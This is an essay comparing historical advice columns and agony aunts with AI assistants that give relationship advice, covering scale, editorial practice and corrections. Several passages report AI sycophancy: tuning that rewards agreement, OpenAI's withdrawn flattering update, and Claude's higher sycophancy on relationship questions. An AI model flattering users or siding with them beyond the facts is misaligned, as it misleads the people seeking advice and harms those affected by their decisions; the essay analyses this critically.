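# What a century of advice columns teaches about relationship advice from AI assistants

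## What is an advice column, and what is its machine counterpart?

An advice column is a regular newspaper or magazine feature that prints readers' personal problems, each with an answer. The British call it a problem page, and its writer an agony aunt. Most of the problems concern courtship, marriage, family or friendship. Letter-writers usually sign with an invented name, and far more people read the column than write to it. The form is more than three centuries old, though the mass-circulation version dates from the 1890s. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have put the same questions to AI assistants, which are general chat systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that run on a language model. Both let people get advice about their private lives cheaply and without facing anyone they know. Unlike a column's answer, which is printed for every reader, an assistant's answer goes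 only to the person who asked.

### From the coffee house to the web forum

The historian Mary Beth Norton credits the Athenian Mercury, a London periodical for coffee-house customers, with the world's first personal advice column. According to Prospect's *The changing meaning of the advice column* (2025), a review of Norton's selection from the periodical, the publisher John Dunton printed a call for questions on 17 March 1691. Readers first asked about science and scripture, such as who Cain's wife was. By the thirteenth issue they were sending personal questions, and "a lady in the country" had asked whether women might write in too. Dunton and two colleagues, one of them a clergyman, told a man whose beloved disliked his red hair where to find a good dyer, and told an unhappy wife to obey her husband.

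The modern column grew out of American newspapers' competition for readers two centuries later. Elizabeth Meriwether Gilmer wrote as "Dorothy Dix" for the New Orleans Picayune, starting in 1896 according to a Time profile from the column's fiftieth year, 1946, or in 1895 according to Care's *Advice Columns*. "Beatrice Fairfax" followed on 20 July 1898 in William Randolph Hearst's New York Evening Journal. According to American Heritage's *Dear Beatrice Fairfax…*, an editor brought three letters about personal troubles to the women's-page office and wanted a story made of them. Marie Manning, a 26-year-old reporter, proposed a standing column instead. Its first instalment warned that families were "notoriously unsympathetic" in love affairs. Manning later said that for many of her correspondents the column was the only way to get an answer from "an unknown and unprejudiced person". One reason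 for the demand, according to Care, was that city life had weakened the household as a place to settle such things.

From 1906 the Jewish Daily Forward in New York ran A Bintel Brief ("a bundle of letters"), a Yiddish advice column for new immigrants. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Makes the Advice Column Uniquely American* discusses Jessica Weisberg's history of American advice-givers. Weisberg finds it obvious that people consult a rabbi, a priest, a teacher or a relative, and is interested in why they seek advice elsewhere. Many of the Forward's readers had left those people behind in Europe, which was presumably part of the reason they wrote to the column.

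In Britain the problem page became a regular feature of the cheap women's weeklies of the 1930s, such as Woman's Own and Woman. The agony aunt at Woman was "Evelyn Home", a pen name that Peggy Makins used for more than three decades.

The American form spread furthest under twin sisters from Iowa. Esther Lederer took over the Ann Landers column at the Chicago Sun-Times in October 1955, after its creator, Ruth Crowley, died suddenly. Lederer's twin, Pauline Phillips, helped with the overflow of letters and then, in 1956, started Dear Abby under the name Abigail Van Buren. Both owed their reach to syndication, the sale of one column to many newspapers, which all printed the same answers. The sisters agreed on nearly everything. Castro's *Advice for the Lonely Hearts*, a magazine report from about 1981, quotes an editor in Austin whose paper carried both columns and who suspected that most readers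 could not tell them apart.

The web did away with the single adviser. On question sites such as Quora, anyone can answer, and Weisberg mentions one man who made a name there with more than 11,000 replies. On Reddit's r/relationship_advice, people post a problem, often from a throwaway account, dozens or hundreds of strangers reply, and votes push some replies to the top. The forum has since also become a source of test cases for AI assistants.

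### How big the columns were

Counts of letters and of client newspapers exist for the best-known American columns.

| Column | Date | Letters | Newspapers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrice Fairfax | 1898 | up to 1,400 a day | 1 | American Heritage |
| Beatrice Fairfax | 1930s | no count | nearly 200 | American Heritage |
| Dorothy Dix | 1930s | 400 to 500 a day | no count | Care |
| Dorothy Dix | 1946 | 1,000 a week | 216 | Time |
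| Dear Abby | about 1981 | 25,000 a week | no count | Castro |
| Ann Landers and Dear Abby together | 1990s or earlier | no count | more than 2,400 | American Heritage |

These figures could mislead. The Fairfax count is a peak, not an average. Dix's mail appears to fall by more than half between the 1930s and 1946, and it may have. But Time also gives her age as 75, nearly ten years too low according to the birth date in Care, and the journalist may have accepted both her age and the letter count without checking.

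Readership figures deserve more suspicion than mail counts. American Heritage puts the readers of all American advice columns at "well over a hundred million" and gives no basis for the estimate. Many such totals came from the syndicates, which were selling the columns and had no reason to count low. The easiest method, adding up the circulation of every client paper, treats each buyer as a reader of the column and counts people twice where a paper carried both sisters. Castro reports that the Modesto Bee, with a circulation of 65,490, once asked its readers to vote on which sister's column to run, and 934 of them did (Landers won, 837 to 97). Many people read a column without caring enough to vote on it, so the turnout doesn't show how many readers the columns had, but it does suggest that a syndicate's "readers" may far outnumber the people who follow the advice closely.

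### How an assistant comes to give advice

A language model, not an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, writes the answer that a worried user receives. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, including books, news sites and web forums. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and training adjusts its internal numbers after each attempt to make the next prediction a little better. A model that predicts well has learned a lot about how people describe their quarrels and how others respond, very likely from old advice columns and Reddit threads, among other sources. At this stage it can continue a letter in any tone, kind or vicious.

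The developers then tune the model on judgements of its answers. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and further training makes replies like it more likely. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example from relationship advice. The company's researchers invented scenarios based on real patterns of conversation and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the responses followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave.

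Tuning of this kind can reward agreement along with quality, because people tend to rate an answer more highly when it takes their side. The result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Anthropic measures sycophancy with a classifier that checks whether the assistant is willing to push back, stays firm when the user objects, gives praise in proportion to merit, and speaks frankly whatever the user hopes to hear. By that measure, Claude was sycophantic more often about relationships than in guidance generally. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for personal or social purposes, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

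A columnist had a different incentive. Her living depended on the page's many readers, so she could risk offending the one who had written in. Manning told a girl pining for a man who had dropped her that she was one of those who "lack pride and self-respect".

### How many people ask

The most direct count comes from Anthropic, whose researchers drew a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, rather than for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of this group, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Relationship guidance therefore came to about 4,500 conversations, or about seven in every thousand of the 639,000. This category is narrower than what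 an advice columnist would cover, because Anthropic counted parenting separately.

The main source for ChatGPT, which has many more users, is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. They classified a representative sample of conversations by machine and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, which OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* went further and called it a myth that AI is becoming a therapist and companion.

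The share is small, but it is a share of messages, and someone who sends forty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce has still asked about the divorce. Surveys count people instead, and they give a different impression. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Elon University's survey of May 2026 found that 27% of adult internet users had turned to AI for at least one personal or social purpose in the previous six months, a loose definition that includes people who only wanted amusement. Of that group, 53% said they go to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 29% had talked over problems in their personal relationships. These figures represent about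 14% and 8% of American adults online.

There is less evidence from other countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that between 55% and 64% of conversations were for personal use. In Brazil, self-reflection was a distinctive part of that use.

No later figure has replaced the 1.9%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but it reports only broad topics and includes relationships under "self-expression". The series also leaves out users who give their age as under 18 (OpenAI, 2026). This gap matters for a comparison with advice columns because most of Manning's first correspondents were in their teens and early twenties.

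### A message is not a letter

Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. About 342 million of these, or 1.9%, were about relationships and personal reflection. That is nearly 13,700 times the 25,000 letters a week that Phillips's office received for Dear Abby.

The gap has probably grown since. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, relayed a Bloomberg report on 3 December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users. If they wrote about their relationships as often as users did in 2025, the weekly figure would be close to 590 million. It could well be higher, because people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), though it could be lower if the share of use devoted to relationships has shrunk.

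Comparing chat messages with letters still overstates how much advice the machine gives. A letter to Dear Abby laid out a whole problem, and its writer expected one reply at most. A chat message may contain only a paragraph of history, a correction, or a follow-up such as "ok, but what if he says no?" *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that relationship chats have more turns than chats about translation or image-making. In some messages in the category, users reflect without asking for anything. The category probably also misses some requests for relationship help, since a request to polish a text to an estranged brother may count as writing.

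If ten messages make one consultation, the 342 million messages become 34 million consultations a week, still almost 1,400 times Dear Abby's mail. Phillips also had competitors, and nobody seems to have added up the mail for all the columns. Even a hundred columns with as much mail as hers would have drawn only 2.5 million letters a week, less than a tenth of the machine's total. The exact ratio is a guess, but no reasonable correction would bring the totals close.

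A syndicated answer reached everyone who read the column, in a thousand towns on the same day. Advice columns may have reached about as many people as AI assistants do now, if we count everyone who comes across a piece of advice and not just those who ask for it.

### How the two differ in structure

An advice column prints replies to a few letters for millions of people to read. Its machine counterpart, the AI assistant, answers millions of people privately. If Dear Abby printed twenty letters a week, that would be fewer than one in a thousand of those that arrived. The other letter-writers could hope only for a private reply from the staff of Phillips, the columnist. The printed advice was mainly for other readers, and she chose letters with them in mind. Readers could also respond, and 227,000 people wrote in when Phillips asked in print whether women over fifty enjoy sex.

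Unlike an advice column, a chat has no audience. If an assistant gives a wife poor advice about her husband, he won't see it in the newspaper, and no reader will write in to object. Anthropic's researchers studied their million conversations with automated tools that hide individual chats, and outsiders know only what the company chooses to publish. Users value this privacy. In Elon University's survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, though only 31% had much trust that their chats were private and confidential.

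Advice columns and AI assistants both concentrate advice in a few sources, but in different ways. Syndication put two sisters' columns in more than 2,400 newspapers. According to Time, Dix often gave the same answer she had given half a century before. An assistant fits its wording to each user, but one model produces all the answers, so any slant it acquired in tuning will appear across all of them. More than half of the people in Elon University's survey regularly used only one chatbot, and 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months. A large part of the country could see a single mistake by Landers, whereas a model's bad habit produces many small mistakes in separate conversations, and the people who receive them have no way to compare answers.

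Speed changes what people ask for. Letter-writers waited days or weeks for an answer, if one came at all. Dix replied to suicidal correspondents by airmail, the fastest means she had. Manning advised an Irish immigrant, torn between a fiancé at home and a new man in New York, not to decide anything for the present, and waiting for the post made everyone delay a little. An assistant replies in seconds, even at three in the morning or in the middle of a quarrel. It will also draft messages for the user, such as a text breaking off an engagement.

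A columnist had only one letter to go on and usually could not ask the writer questions. In 1898 a wife told Manning that her husband kept her short of money, was "very abusive sometimes" and had recently tripped her to the floor. Manning could not ask how often he was abusive or whether the children were safe. She suggested a quiet talk about the allowance. An assistant can ask such questions before giving advice, and the user can fill in what the first message left out. Users can also argue with the advice, and they pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, more often than on any other subject that Anthropic tracked. A longer exchange may give the assistant a fuller picture, or only give the user more chances to get the answer they wanted.

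Advice columnists seldom knew anything about a letter-writer beyond the letter, but their advice was public, and anyone with saved clippings or access to a library could compare what Ann Landers wrote in 1955 with what she wrote in 1975. Several AI assistants now keep notes from a user's earlier chats, so advice given in June may draw on a complaint the user made about her husband in March. Those notes are stored in her account, where her husband cannot read or correct them.

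The last difference is that columns had a named author, though several writers could share one name. The Journal owned the name Beatrice Fairfax, and when Manning gave up the column in 1905, it handed the name to a successor whose cloying style appalled her. Manning took the column back after losing her money in the crash of 1929. When she died in 1945, it passed to Marion Clyde McCarroll, who kept it until 1966. Readers wrote to Miss Fairfax throughout, much as people keep writing to ChatGPT when OpenAI changes the model behind the name.

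Still, each Miss Fairfax was a woman with her own life to draw on, and the later columnists became celebrities whose conduct readers could compare with their advice. It is debatable whether this ever gave them authority. The reviewer in Prospect asks what excuse today's advice-seekers have for deferring to "some arbitrary other", when editors may pick a columnist for fame alone. But readers could at least decide that a particular woman was a fool and stop writing to her. Someone who thinks an assistant's advice is bad can complain only to a company, where no one wrote the advice.

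## What rules did columnists and editors work by?

Advice columnists seldom published the rules they worked by, so historians have reconstructed them from memoirs, interviews and the columns themselves. The fullest reconstruction for Britain is Loughran's *Sex, relationships and 'everyday psychology' on British magazine problem pages, c. 1960–1990* (2022), which draws on more than 900 letters and answers from Woman's Own and on interviews with former agony aunts. In one letter, from January 1979, a woman married for six years wrote that her husband preferred masturbation to sex with her and that she could hardly bear him to touch her. They blamed each other and saw no point in going to a marriage counsellor while they disagreed about the cause. Several people handled a letter like hers before it appeared in Woman's Own, which sold more than a million copies a week.

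### From the postbag to the page

According to The Irish Times' *Agony aunt with attitude*, the Ann Landers office received as many as 2,000 letters a day. Landers (Esther Lederer) often read them in the bath and reckoned on getting through 800 before the water went cold. Reading 800 letters in an hour would have allowed less than five seconds for each, so either she was joking or she could tell at a glance which ones deserved a second look. British agony aunts handled hundreds of letters a week with the help of a small staff.

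Landers chose the letters for print herself. In Time's *Interview with ANN LANDERS* she called the selection the "lifeblood" of the column and said she had to be alone when she read. She also had to spot hoaxes. In a November column, Landers (1980) doubted a letter from a supposed cross-dresser, replying that a man who could not risk being discovered would be unlikely to try on high heels in a shoe shop. She had suspected the letter came from New Haven, because she thought Yale students wrote the best fakes, but it was postmarked Portland, Maine.

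A genuine letter still had to interest other readers. Each week Woman's Own aimed for a mix of letters from teenagers, housewives and older women, on problems from friendship to ageing. Columnists favour letters whose answers will help a wide range of readers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Timing also ruled out some letters. A high-school senior told E. Jean Carroll of Elle that she could not afford shoes to match her prom dress. The magazine went to press too far ahead for a printed answer to help, so Carroll sent her the money.

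Columnists could also pass over letters on a subject that came up too often. Carolyn Hax of the Washington Post decided to feature Donald Trump less after some readers asked for a different conversation. Alison Green, who runs the work advice site Ask a Manager, told Poynter (2021) that readers begged her early in the pandemic to stop publishing letters about Covid-19. Soon afterwards, about three-quarters of the questions she received were about it. Because columnists chose letters partly to avoid boring readers, the printed ones may not reflect their times as closely as journalists and historians suggest when they call advice columns a barometer.

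The letters were then cut. Woman's Own ran the 1979 letter under the heading "I Have to Force Myself to Make Love to My Husband", but in the letter as printed, the woman had to force herself "to have sex with him". Someone at the magazine seems to have picked the most startling line for the heading and made it more polite.

Columns withheld letter writers' names, and American ones often printed an invented signature with a town. In a column reprinted in *Classic Ann Landers* (2022), Landers's readers discuss "Sleepless in Little River, S.C.", whose new husband yelled at her for hours. The signature hid her from strangers, but her husband, and neighbours in a place as small as Little River, may still have recognised her.

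Readers had to trust that the printed letters were in the letter-writers' own words. *Quintessential advice columnist Ann Landers dead at age 83* (Currie, 2002), an Associated Press obituary, reports that Landers issued a national apology in 1993 for adding inflammatory remarks to a letter from a charity watchdog group. The group could compare the printed letter with what it had sent. An unhappy wife whose letter was altered might have kept no copy, and she would have had to identify herself to complain publicly.

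Columnists wrote to a tight word limit, which got tighter over the century. Kanervo, Jones and White's *One Hundred Years of Advice* compared samples of Dorothy Dix and Dear Abby and found that Dix's columns were about three times as long as Abby's, with sentences about a quarter longer. Formulas based on word and sentence length put Dix's columns at a level for readers with eight to ten years of schooling and Abby's at six or seven. Arthur Brisbane, Dix's editor at the New York Evening Journal, had told her to remember that newspaper readers were busy, tired or uneducated. He tested his own sentences by imagining his old German housekeeper reading them. Dix may not have taken much notice of his advice, since the simplest of her pieces in the sample dates from 1896, before she worked for him.

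A short answer to a single letter left little room to explain where a problem came from. Loughran argues that agony aunts therefore stuck to steps the letter-writer could take, such as talking to her husband, sending for a leaflet or ringing a clinic. "Mary Grant", the house name for the agony aunt at Woman's Own, told the wife in 1979 that it was irrelevant who had started the trouble. She said that both partners kept it going and that somebody had to make the first move and book a counsellor.

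### The private reply

Most letters never appeared in print. British magazines and newspapers promised to answer these by post and paid staff to do it. A reader who wanted more than the printed advice sent a stamped addressed envelope and got back a leaflet or a list of books. Agony aunts wrote many of the leaflets themselves. Woman's Own offered one called "Afraid To Make Love" to a 22-year-old who was about to marry and dreaded sex. In the 1960s the magazine also printed short, coded answers about venereal disease in a corner of the page, for readers whose letters it would not print.

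Replies went out under the columnist's name, whoever had drafted them. Ann Lovell worked behind the scenes for Virginia Ironside, the agony aunt at Woman, before getting her own page at Bella. In 1999, when Lovell's daughter was dying and Lovell could not cope with the letters, Deidre Sanders of The Sun lent her team of assistants to answer them. Sanders told Loughran that she regarded her reply service as "sacrosanct". By 2022 it was the only one left in the British press. The last one at a women's magazine had closed nearly thirty years earlier.

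This service was the part of a column's work most like what an assistant does. Unnamed staff answered each person's question in a house style. Only the person who asked saw the answer, so no other reader could object to it. The safeguard was the agony aunt, who oversaw the replies and was responsible for them.

### What agony aunts thought they owed, and to whom

Ironside, who ran the page at Woman from 1978 to 1993, said that an agony aunt "is a journalist, and one must never forget that". She thought counsellors would give readers waffle. Her predecessor, Anna Raeburn, said that other qualifications, however grand, were worthless in the mass media without the ability to communicate. Suzie Hayman of Essentials remembered a problem page from the early 2000s that appeared under a celebrity's name but was plainly written by a very good psychotherapist. Hayman admired the advice but thought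 it far too dense for readers to enjoy.

Columnists also felt responsible to the people who wrote to them. Marjorie Proops of the Daily Mirror spoke of the "heavy responsibility" of advising people who would probably do what she told them, and she could lose a night's sleep over an especially dreadful letter. Raeburn said that sometimes your best isn't enough, and that the work should take a toll on you if you do it properly. Landers, by contrast, said she had learned early to take the problems seriously but not too personally. Irma Kurtz, who answered letters at Cosmopolitan from 1972 to 2015, said the letters had taught her the job, though from the mid-1980s more of her colleagues also took counselling courses.

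Columnists disagreed about how far to direct people. Hayman described three stages: get the story, help the person understand it, then give them options for acting on it themselves. Angela Willans, who was writing as "Mary Grant" by the end of the 1970s, was often blunter. She told one letter-writer having an affair to "finish with him, and stick to it".

Retired columnists have good reason to remember sleepless nights when they talk to a historian. The private replies are better evidence that columnists took the duty seriously, because a publisher had to pay for these replies and could not print them.

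### Taboo words and legal limits

Editors also decided which words a columnist could use. On the Evelyn Home page in *Woman* magazine, Peggy Makins could not print the word "bottom", even to refer to the bottom of a garden, according to The Spectator Australia's *Problems shared* (2023). Readers who asked about sex got their answers by post, in plain brown envelopes.

In America, any newspaper that bought a syndicated column could refuse to print it. Landers told Time that she ran a letter on homosexuality in her first year, and that the publisher in St. Joseph, Michigan, refused it and put a box on his front page saying the subject was unfit for a family newspaper. By her account, everybody in town ran out to buy the Detroit Free Press. Currie reports that editors barred Landers from the subject altogether when she began. Both accounts could be true, since one editor's ban did not bind the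 others, and Landers may have enjoyed telling the story of a publisher whose refusal backfired.

Some parents also censored the column. In *Unfit to read?*, Landers printed a letter from a Boston mother of three girls between 11 and 15, who asked, "Don't you have an editor?" The mother had to get to the newspaper before her daughters did. Twice in one week she had torn out the column, once because of a letter about painful intercourse. When the girls noticed the missing page, there was always a fight.

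The law set a stricter limit. Until Parliament passed two reforming acts in 1967, abortion was a crime in England except in narrow circumstances, and all sex between men was illegal. An agony aunt who told a pregnant girl where to find an abortionist would have been helping to arrange a crime. Loughran finds that the reforms "eventually" made it possible for editors to print letters on these subjects, which suggests that editors stayed cautious after the legal danger had passed.

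### How mistakes came to light

Some of a column's thousands of readers might know a problem from experience that few columnists had, and columnists printed their replies to earlier letters. In a 1999 column reprinted in *Classic Ann Landers* (2017), a reader responded to "Sleepless", who would not leave her shouting husband because she did not want to disrupt her 15-year-old son's life. The reader, who had lived with a belittling stepfather from age 6 to 12, told her that the boy's life was already being disrupted.

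Kanervo and colleagues found that readers rarely challenged Dix, whereas Abby often gave an opinion and invited readers to debate it. They attributed this to age, since Dix heard from many young people who wanted to know what to do, and Abby from retired people who had views of their own. But Dix chose which letters to print, so perhaps she did not want to print objections, and the columns alone can't show which explanation is right.

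Corrections of fact depended on someone being willing to print them. While on holiday in the summer of 1990, Landers reran some favourite columns, including one that passed on, as a true story, an urban legend about a man who buys a Porsche for $50. Deseret News' *Advice columnist taken in by legends again* (1990) reports that dozens of readers across the United States and Canada knew the story was false and posted the clipping to the paper's own writer on urban legends.

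In March 2004 an editor at a client newspaper read a forthcoming Dear Abby column and thought one of the letters sounded familiar. The letter, from a 34-year-old mother of three in a love triangle, was another false story, copied from the troubles of the cartoon character Marge Simpson. The syndicate withdrew the column, but a few newspapers ran it anyway, according to the fact-checking site Snopes.

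The most embarrassing case involved real letters. In 1982 newspapers revealed that Landers had been recycling old material, as Currie recounts. She admitted to using old letters in recent columns, according to J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in San Francisco. The concealment made it a scandal. In 1998 she reran a column from 1982 at a reader's request and said so in print, in *Column Just As Appropriate Today*. Her syndicate's later reprints note the year of the letters. Readers who think a letter is new imagine a person waiting for the answer. Nobody was waiting for answers to the recycled letters, and advice that suited the year of the original might have been outdated.

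Landers had to answer for all this because readers knew who she was. In 1995 she apologised for an ethnic slur against Pope John Paul II. When her marriage ended in 1975, she told her readers and admitted that "the lady with all the answers" had none for this. But the name only partly guaranteed accountability, because more than one person had used it. Slate quotes an exchange from the early 1990s in which a reader complained about some decades-old advice, and Lederer replied that the Ann Landers who gave it was Ruth Crowley, who had died in 1955.

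Jeanne Phillips, who had taken over Dear Abby from her mother, retired in July 2026, and a team of editors at Andrews McMeel Syndication now writes the answers. In her farewell, *Jeanne Phillips bids adieu as 'Dear Abby' endures* (2026), Phillips thanked her readers as friends. The company's president promised that the editors understood "the essence of Dear Abby", according to an announcement quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Publisher Continues Beloved 'Dear Abby' Column* (2026). People who train an AI assistant to keep a steady character from one model to the next arguably need a similar understanding.

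### Misery as entertainment

Nathanael West's novel Miss Lonelyhearts (1933) is the best-known attack on the advice column. Its hero takes on a newspaper's column as a joke, hoping for promotion, but he soon stops finding the letters funny. A girl born without a nose asks him whether she should kill herself, and he has nothing to offer her. His editor, who finds it all hilarious, dictates mocking replies. In West's view, the newspaper got people's suffering for free and sold it to readers who enjoyed it.

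The charge has some support in British newspapers of the 1980s. The historian Adrian Bingham, whose work Loughran discusses, finds that their problem pages turned to "sexualised entertainment" and played down their role as educators, though he credits earlier pages with changing British attitudes to sex. Women's magazines, by contrast, began to advertise their agony aunts' qualifications in the same years, partly for commercial reasons. Newspapers had hired away the best-known agony aunts by offering higher salaries and many more readers, and the magazines needed to look different.

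Advice columns made fun of letter-writers even before the tabloids. In 1902 a young woman wrote to Woman's Life calling herself "an ugly toad". The magazine replied that she must expect to be plain if she lounged by the fire and ate sweets all day.

Columnists mostly accept that they are entertainers, and those who spoke to CJR ranked entertaining readers above helping them. Cary Tennis, who wrote for Salon, said readers come for the problems, because people's problems are fascinating. Landers got some of her most excited mail about which way to hang toilet paper. Columnists defend this by saying that a lively page reaches people who would never sit down with a counsellor. Many letter-writers had already failed to find help elsewhere or had turned it down. Others were too embarrassed to ask a doctor about sex, or did not know a clinic existed, and got plain information from the page. Young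 people in particular used it to learn what their parents had not told them.

That is a good argument for making columns readable, but it doesn't justify the unkind reply to the "ugly toad", since a kind one would have been just as easy to read. It also doesn't justify choosing a letter for its sexual detail if readers learn nothing from the answer.

### What advice was worth to a publisher

Publishers openly used advice columns to win readers. Hearst's Evening Journal was competing with Joseph Pulitzer's newspapers when it launched Beatrice Fairfax. Under Crowley, Ann Landers never ran in more than 26 newspapers, but Lederer raised the number to 110 within eighteen months, according to Slate. In *DEAR MARGO*, Stephens (2026) recalls that when he was managing editor of Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, Landers did well in survey after survey, "so we kept her on to help sell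 newspapers".

Syndicates sold columns with exclusive rights to a territory, so a newspaper that bought one could keep it from nearby competitors. Paul Zilly, publisher of a small daily in Crystal Lake, Illinois, complained that his readers asked for Ann Landers or Dear Abby in every survey, but that he could not get Abby because his paper was too close to the Chicago Tribune.

The same loyalty sells subscriptions online. Slate ran Dear Prudence as its only advice column for two decades. In 2018 its managers studied their traffic and found that the column's readers were the ones they most wanted, because they came back, read the archives and joined the live chats. Slate has since added columns on parenting, pets, sex and money. By 2021 advice was among the biggest drivers of its paid memberships, according to Poynter.

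The need to sell copies sometimes helped letter-writers. Sales paid for the reply services, and a dull column would have gone unread and helped nobody. But it harmed letter-writers when publishers could attract more readers by making the page cruder, as newspapers found in the 1980s.

### The rules that developers publish

AI companies have published the kind of rules that editors mostly kept private. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution explains why Anthropic wants certain conduct from Claude and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. It tells Claude to avoid flattery, not to encourage unhealthy reliance on itself, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them by default.

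Claude usually cannot check who is writing, so Anthropic suggests in the constitution that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the way of responding that would be best across all of them. Landers also had to think about people she would never meet, but her readers all saw the same answer and could tell her when it didn't fit.

In August 2025 OpenAI made a more specific promise. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, it said, ChatGPT should not give an answer. It should ask questions, go through the arguments on each side and help the person think. This resembles Hayman's third stage. Amy Dickinson, who wrote the syndicated column Ask Amy, told CJR that she wanted people to develop a strong inner voice. Sophia Benoit, a former GQ columnist, told Poynter that she never wants to suggest there is one very obvious right answer.

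Willans's "finish with him" would have failed OpenAI's test, but she had only a few lines and no way to ask questions. An assistant can ask, so it has less excuse for deciding quickly. It can also err by being evasive. In one of her last columns, Landers answered "Desperate in Des Moines", whose husband was keeping his income from her and planning to sell the house. Landers told her to see a lawyer immediately. Patiently discussing the pros and cons would have served this woman badly if it delayed the call. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant can leave the decision about the marriage to her and still be direct about the lawyer, but a model trained to hold back about the marriage may well hold back about the lawyer too.

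Publishing a rule lets outsiders hold the company to it, but does not ensure that the assistant follows it. Anthropic found that Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about relationships than in guidance conversations overall. Those conversations date from March and April 2026, at least a month after the new constitution came out. Anthropic may have trained some of the models involved before it finished the text, but older versions of the constitution did not recommend flattery either.

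### Which checks have a counterpart

The editor who recognised Marge Simpson read the column before readers did, but nobody reads an assistant's answer before the user does. Developers instead test a model before release by running it through large numbers of sample conversations and grading the results. This can reveal a habit that no editor would notice from a single answer, such as taking the user's side too readily. But it can't catch a particular bad answer before a user receives it.

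Tests also help only if someone acts on the results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the update that had made its model flattering. The company says that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because its other measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Newspaper editors could face a similar conflict when they had doubts about something that sold well.

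OpenAI's withdrawal was a kind of retraction, and it began within days, faster than most. The company also explained itself publicly. But Landers apologized for printed words that everyone could look up, while a woman who had asked ChatGPT about her marriage that week could not tell from OpenAI's announcement whether her own answer had been distorted.

AI assistants have no counterpart to rebuttal by other readers. If "Sleepless" had asked an assistant, the reader with the stepfather would never have heard of her. Users post some of their chats on forums, and journalists print the worst of them, but users decide what to post and are least likely to post answers that pleased them. Private replies from an agony aunt had the same weakness, but Proops or Sanders could keep an eye on several hundred a week. No one person can do that for the messages ChatGPT receives about relationships. The company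 that wrote the assistant's rules also runs the automated classifiers that look for patterns in those messages.

An AI company's wish to keep users resembles a publication's wish for circulation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't judge success by the time people spend in ChatGPT, but that it does pay attention to whether they return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. Slate's managers reasoned similarly about Dear Prudence. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because they benefit from it. A company cannot tell from return visits alone whether people come back for that reason.

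Circulation and retention create different temptations for the adviser, though. A newspaper earned its money from onlookers, so it was tempted to make the letter-writer's troubles amusing to them. An assistant's income depends on the person with the troubles, so the temptation is to please her, and experiments suggest that flattering answers do. People who have just been told they are right seldom complain, unlike the Boston mother who tore up her newspaper and wrote in to say so.

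## How can an adviser judge a quarrel from one side's account?

People who ask for advice about a quarrel choose where the story starts and which of their own remarks to repeat, and even a scrupulous account leaves out what the other person was thinking. An adviser who takes the account at face value may encourage someone selfish, but may fail someone in trouble by distrusting it. Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, warns that a chatbot can build a confident explanation on one partner's story, whereas a trained professional would ask about gaps in it. Advice columnists could not ask, so they found ways to answer that depended less on knowing who was right.

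### How agony aunts read a letter

The wife who wrote to Woman's Own in January 1979 about her husband's masturbation did at least report his complaint that she was cold. Mary Grant refused to choose between them. She said people still approached marriage problems in the spirit of the old divorce law, which looked for one guilty partner and one innocent one, an idea she called "never applicable to the complexities of human relations". The wife suspected that her husband was lying about having given up masturbation, and Grant could not find out. By refusing to assign guilt, she could give advice that didn't depend on whether he was lying.

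Grant was less neutral when a letter undermined itself. In 1973 a 16-year-old wrote that she was annoyed at no longer being a virgin but did not regret having sex with her boyfriend. Grant told her that "regret is what your letter is all about". In 1979 a married woman called it inevitable that a man had become her lover. Grant asked, "What's so inevitable about hurling yourself out of a safe, loving, happy marriage"? In both cases she used the letter as evidence against its writer, which is one of the few checks available to an adviser who hears only one side.

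Angela Willans, who by 1981 was running the page under her own name, was even sharper. In the late 1980s she told a married woman having an affair, "The stress and depression are entirely your choice". Willans wrote that the woman and her lover were cheating everybody, including each other, and that she should go back to her husband and explain what had gone wrong. Loughran finds that married women having affairs got much the same advice in the 1960s. She says agony aunts were annoyed by letter-writers who claimed they could not help themselves, and were gentler with people who admitted fault. One woman, whose lover abandoned her after she left her husband, was told to "be less hard" on herself.

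These rebukes made practical sense because the letter-writer is the only person in the quarrel the adviser can reach, so the advice can change only her conduct. Agreeing about her husband's faults might have comforted her, but it would not have changed him. Willans sometimes went further than her evidence, though. She assured the woman having the affair that her husband would "show some feeling for you if you show some for him", although Willans had never heard from him.

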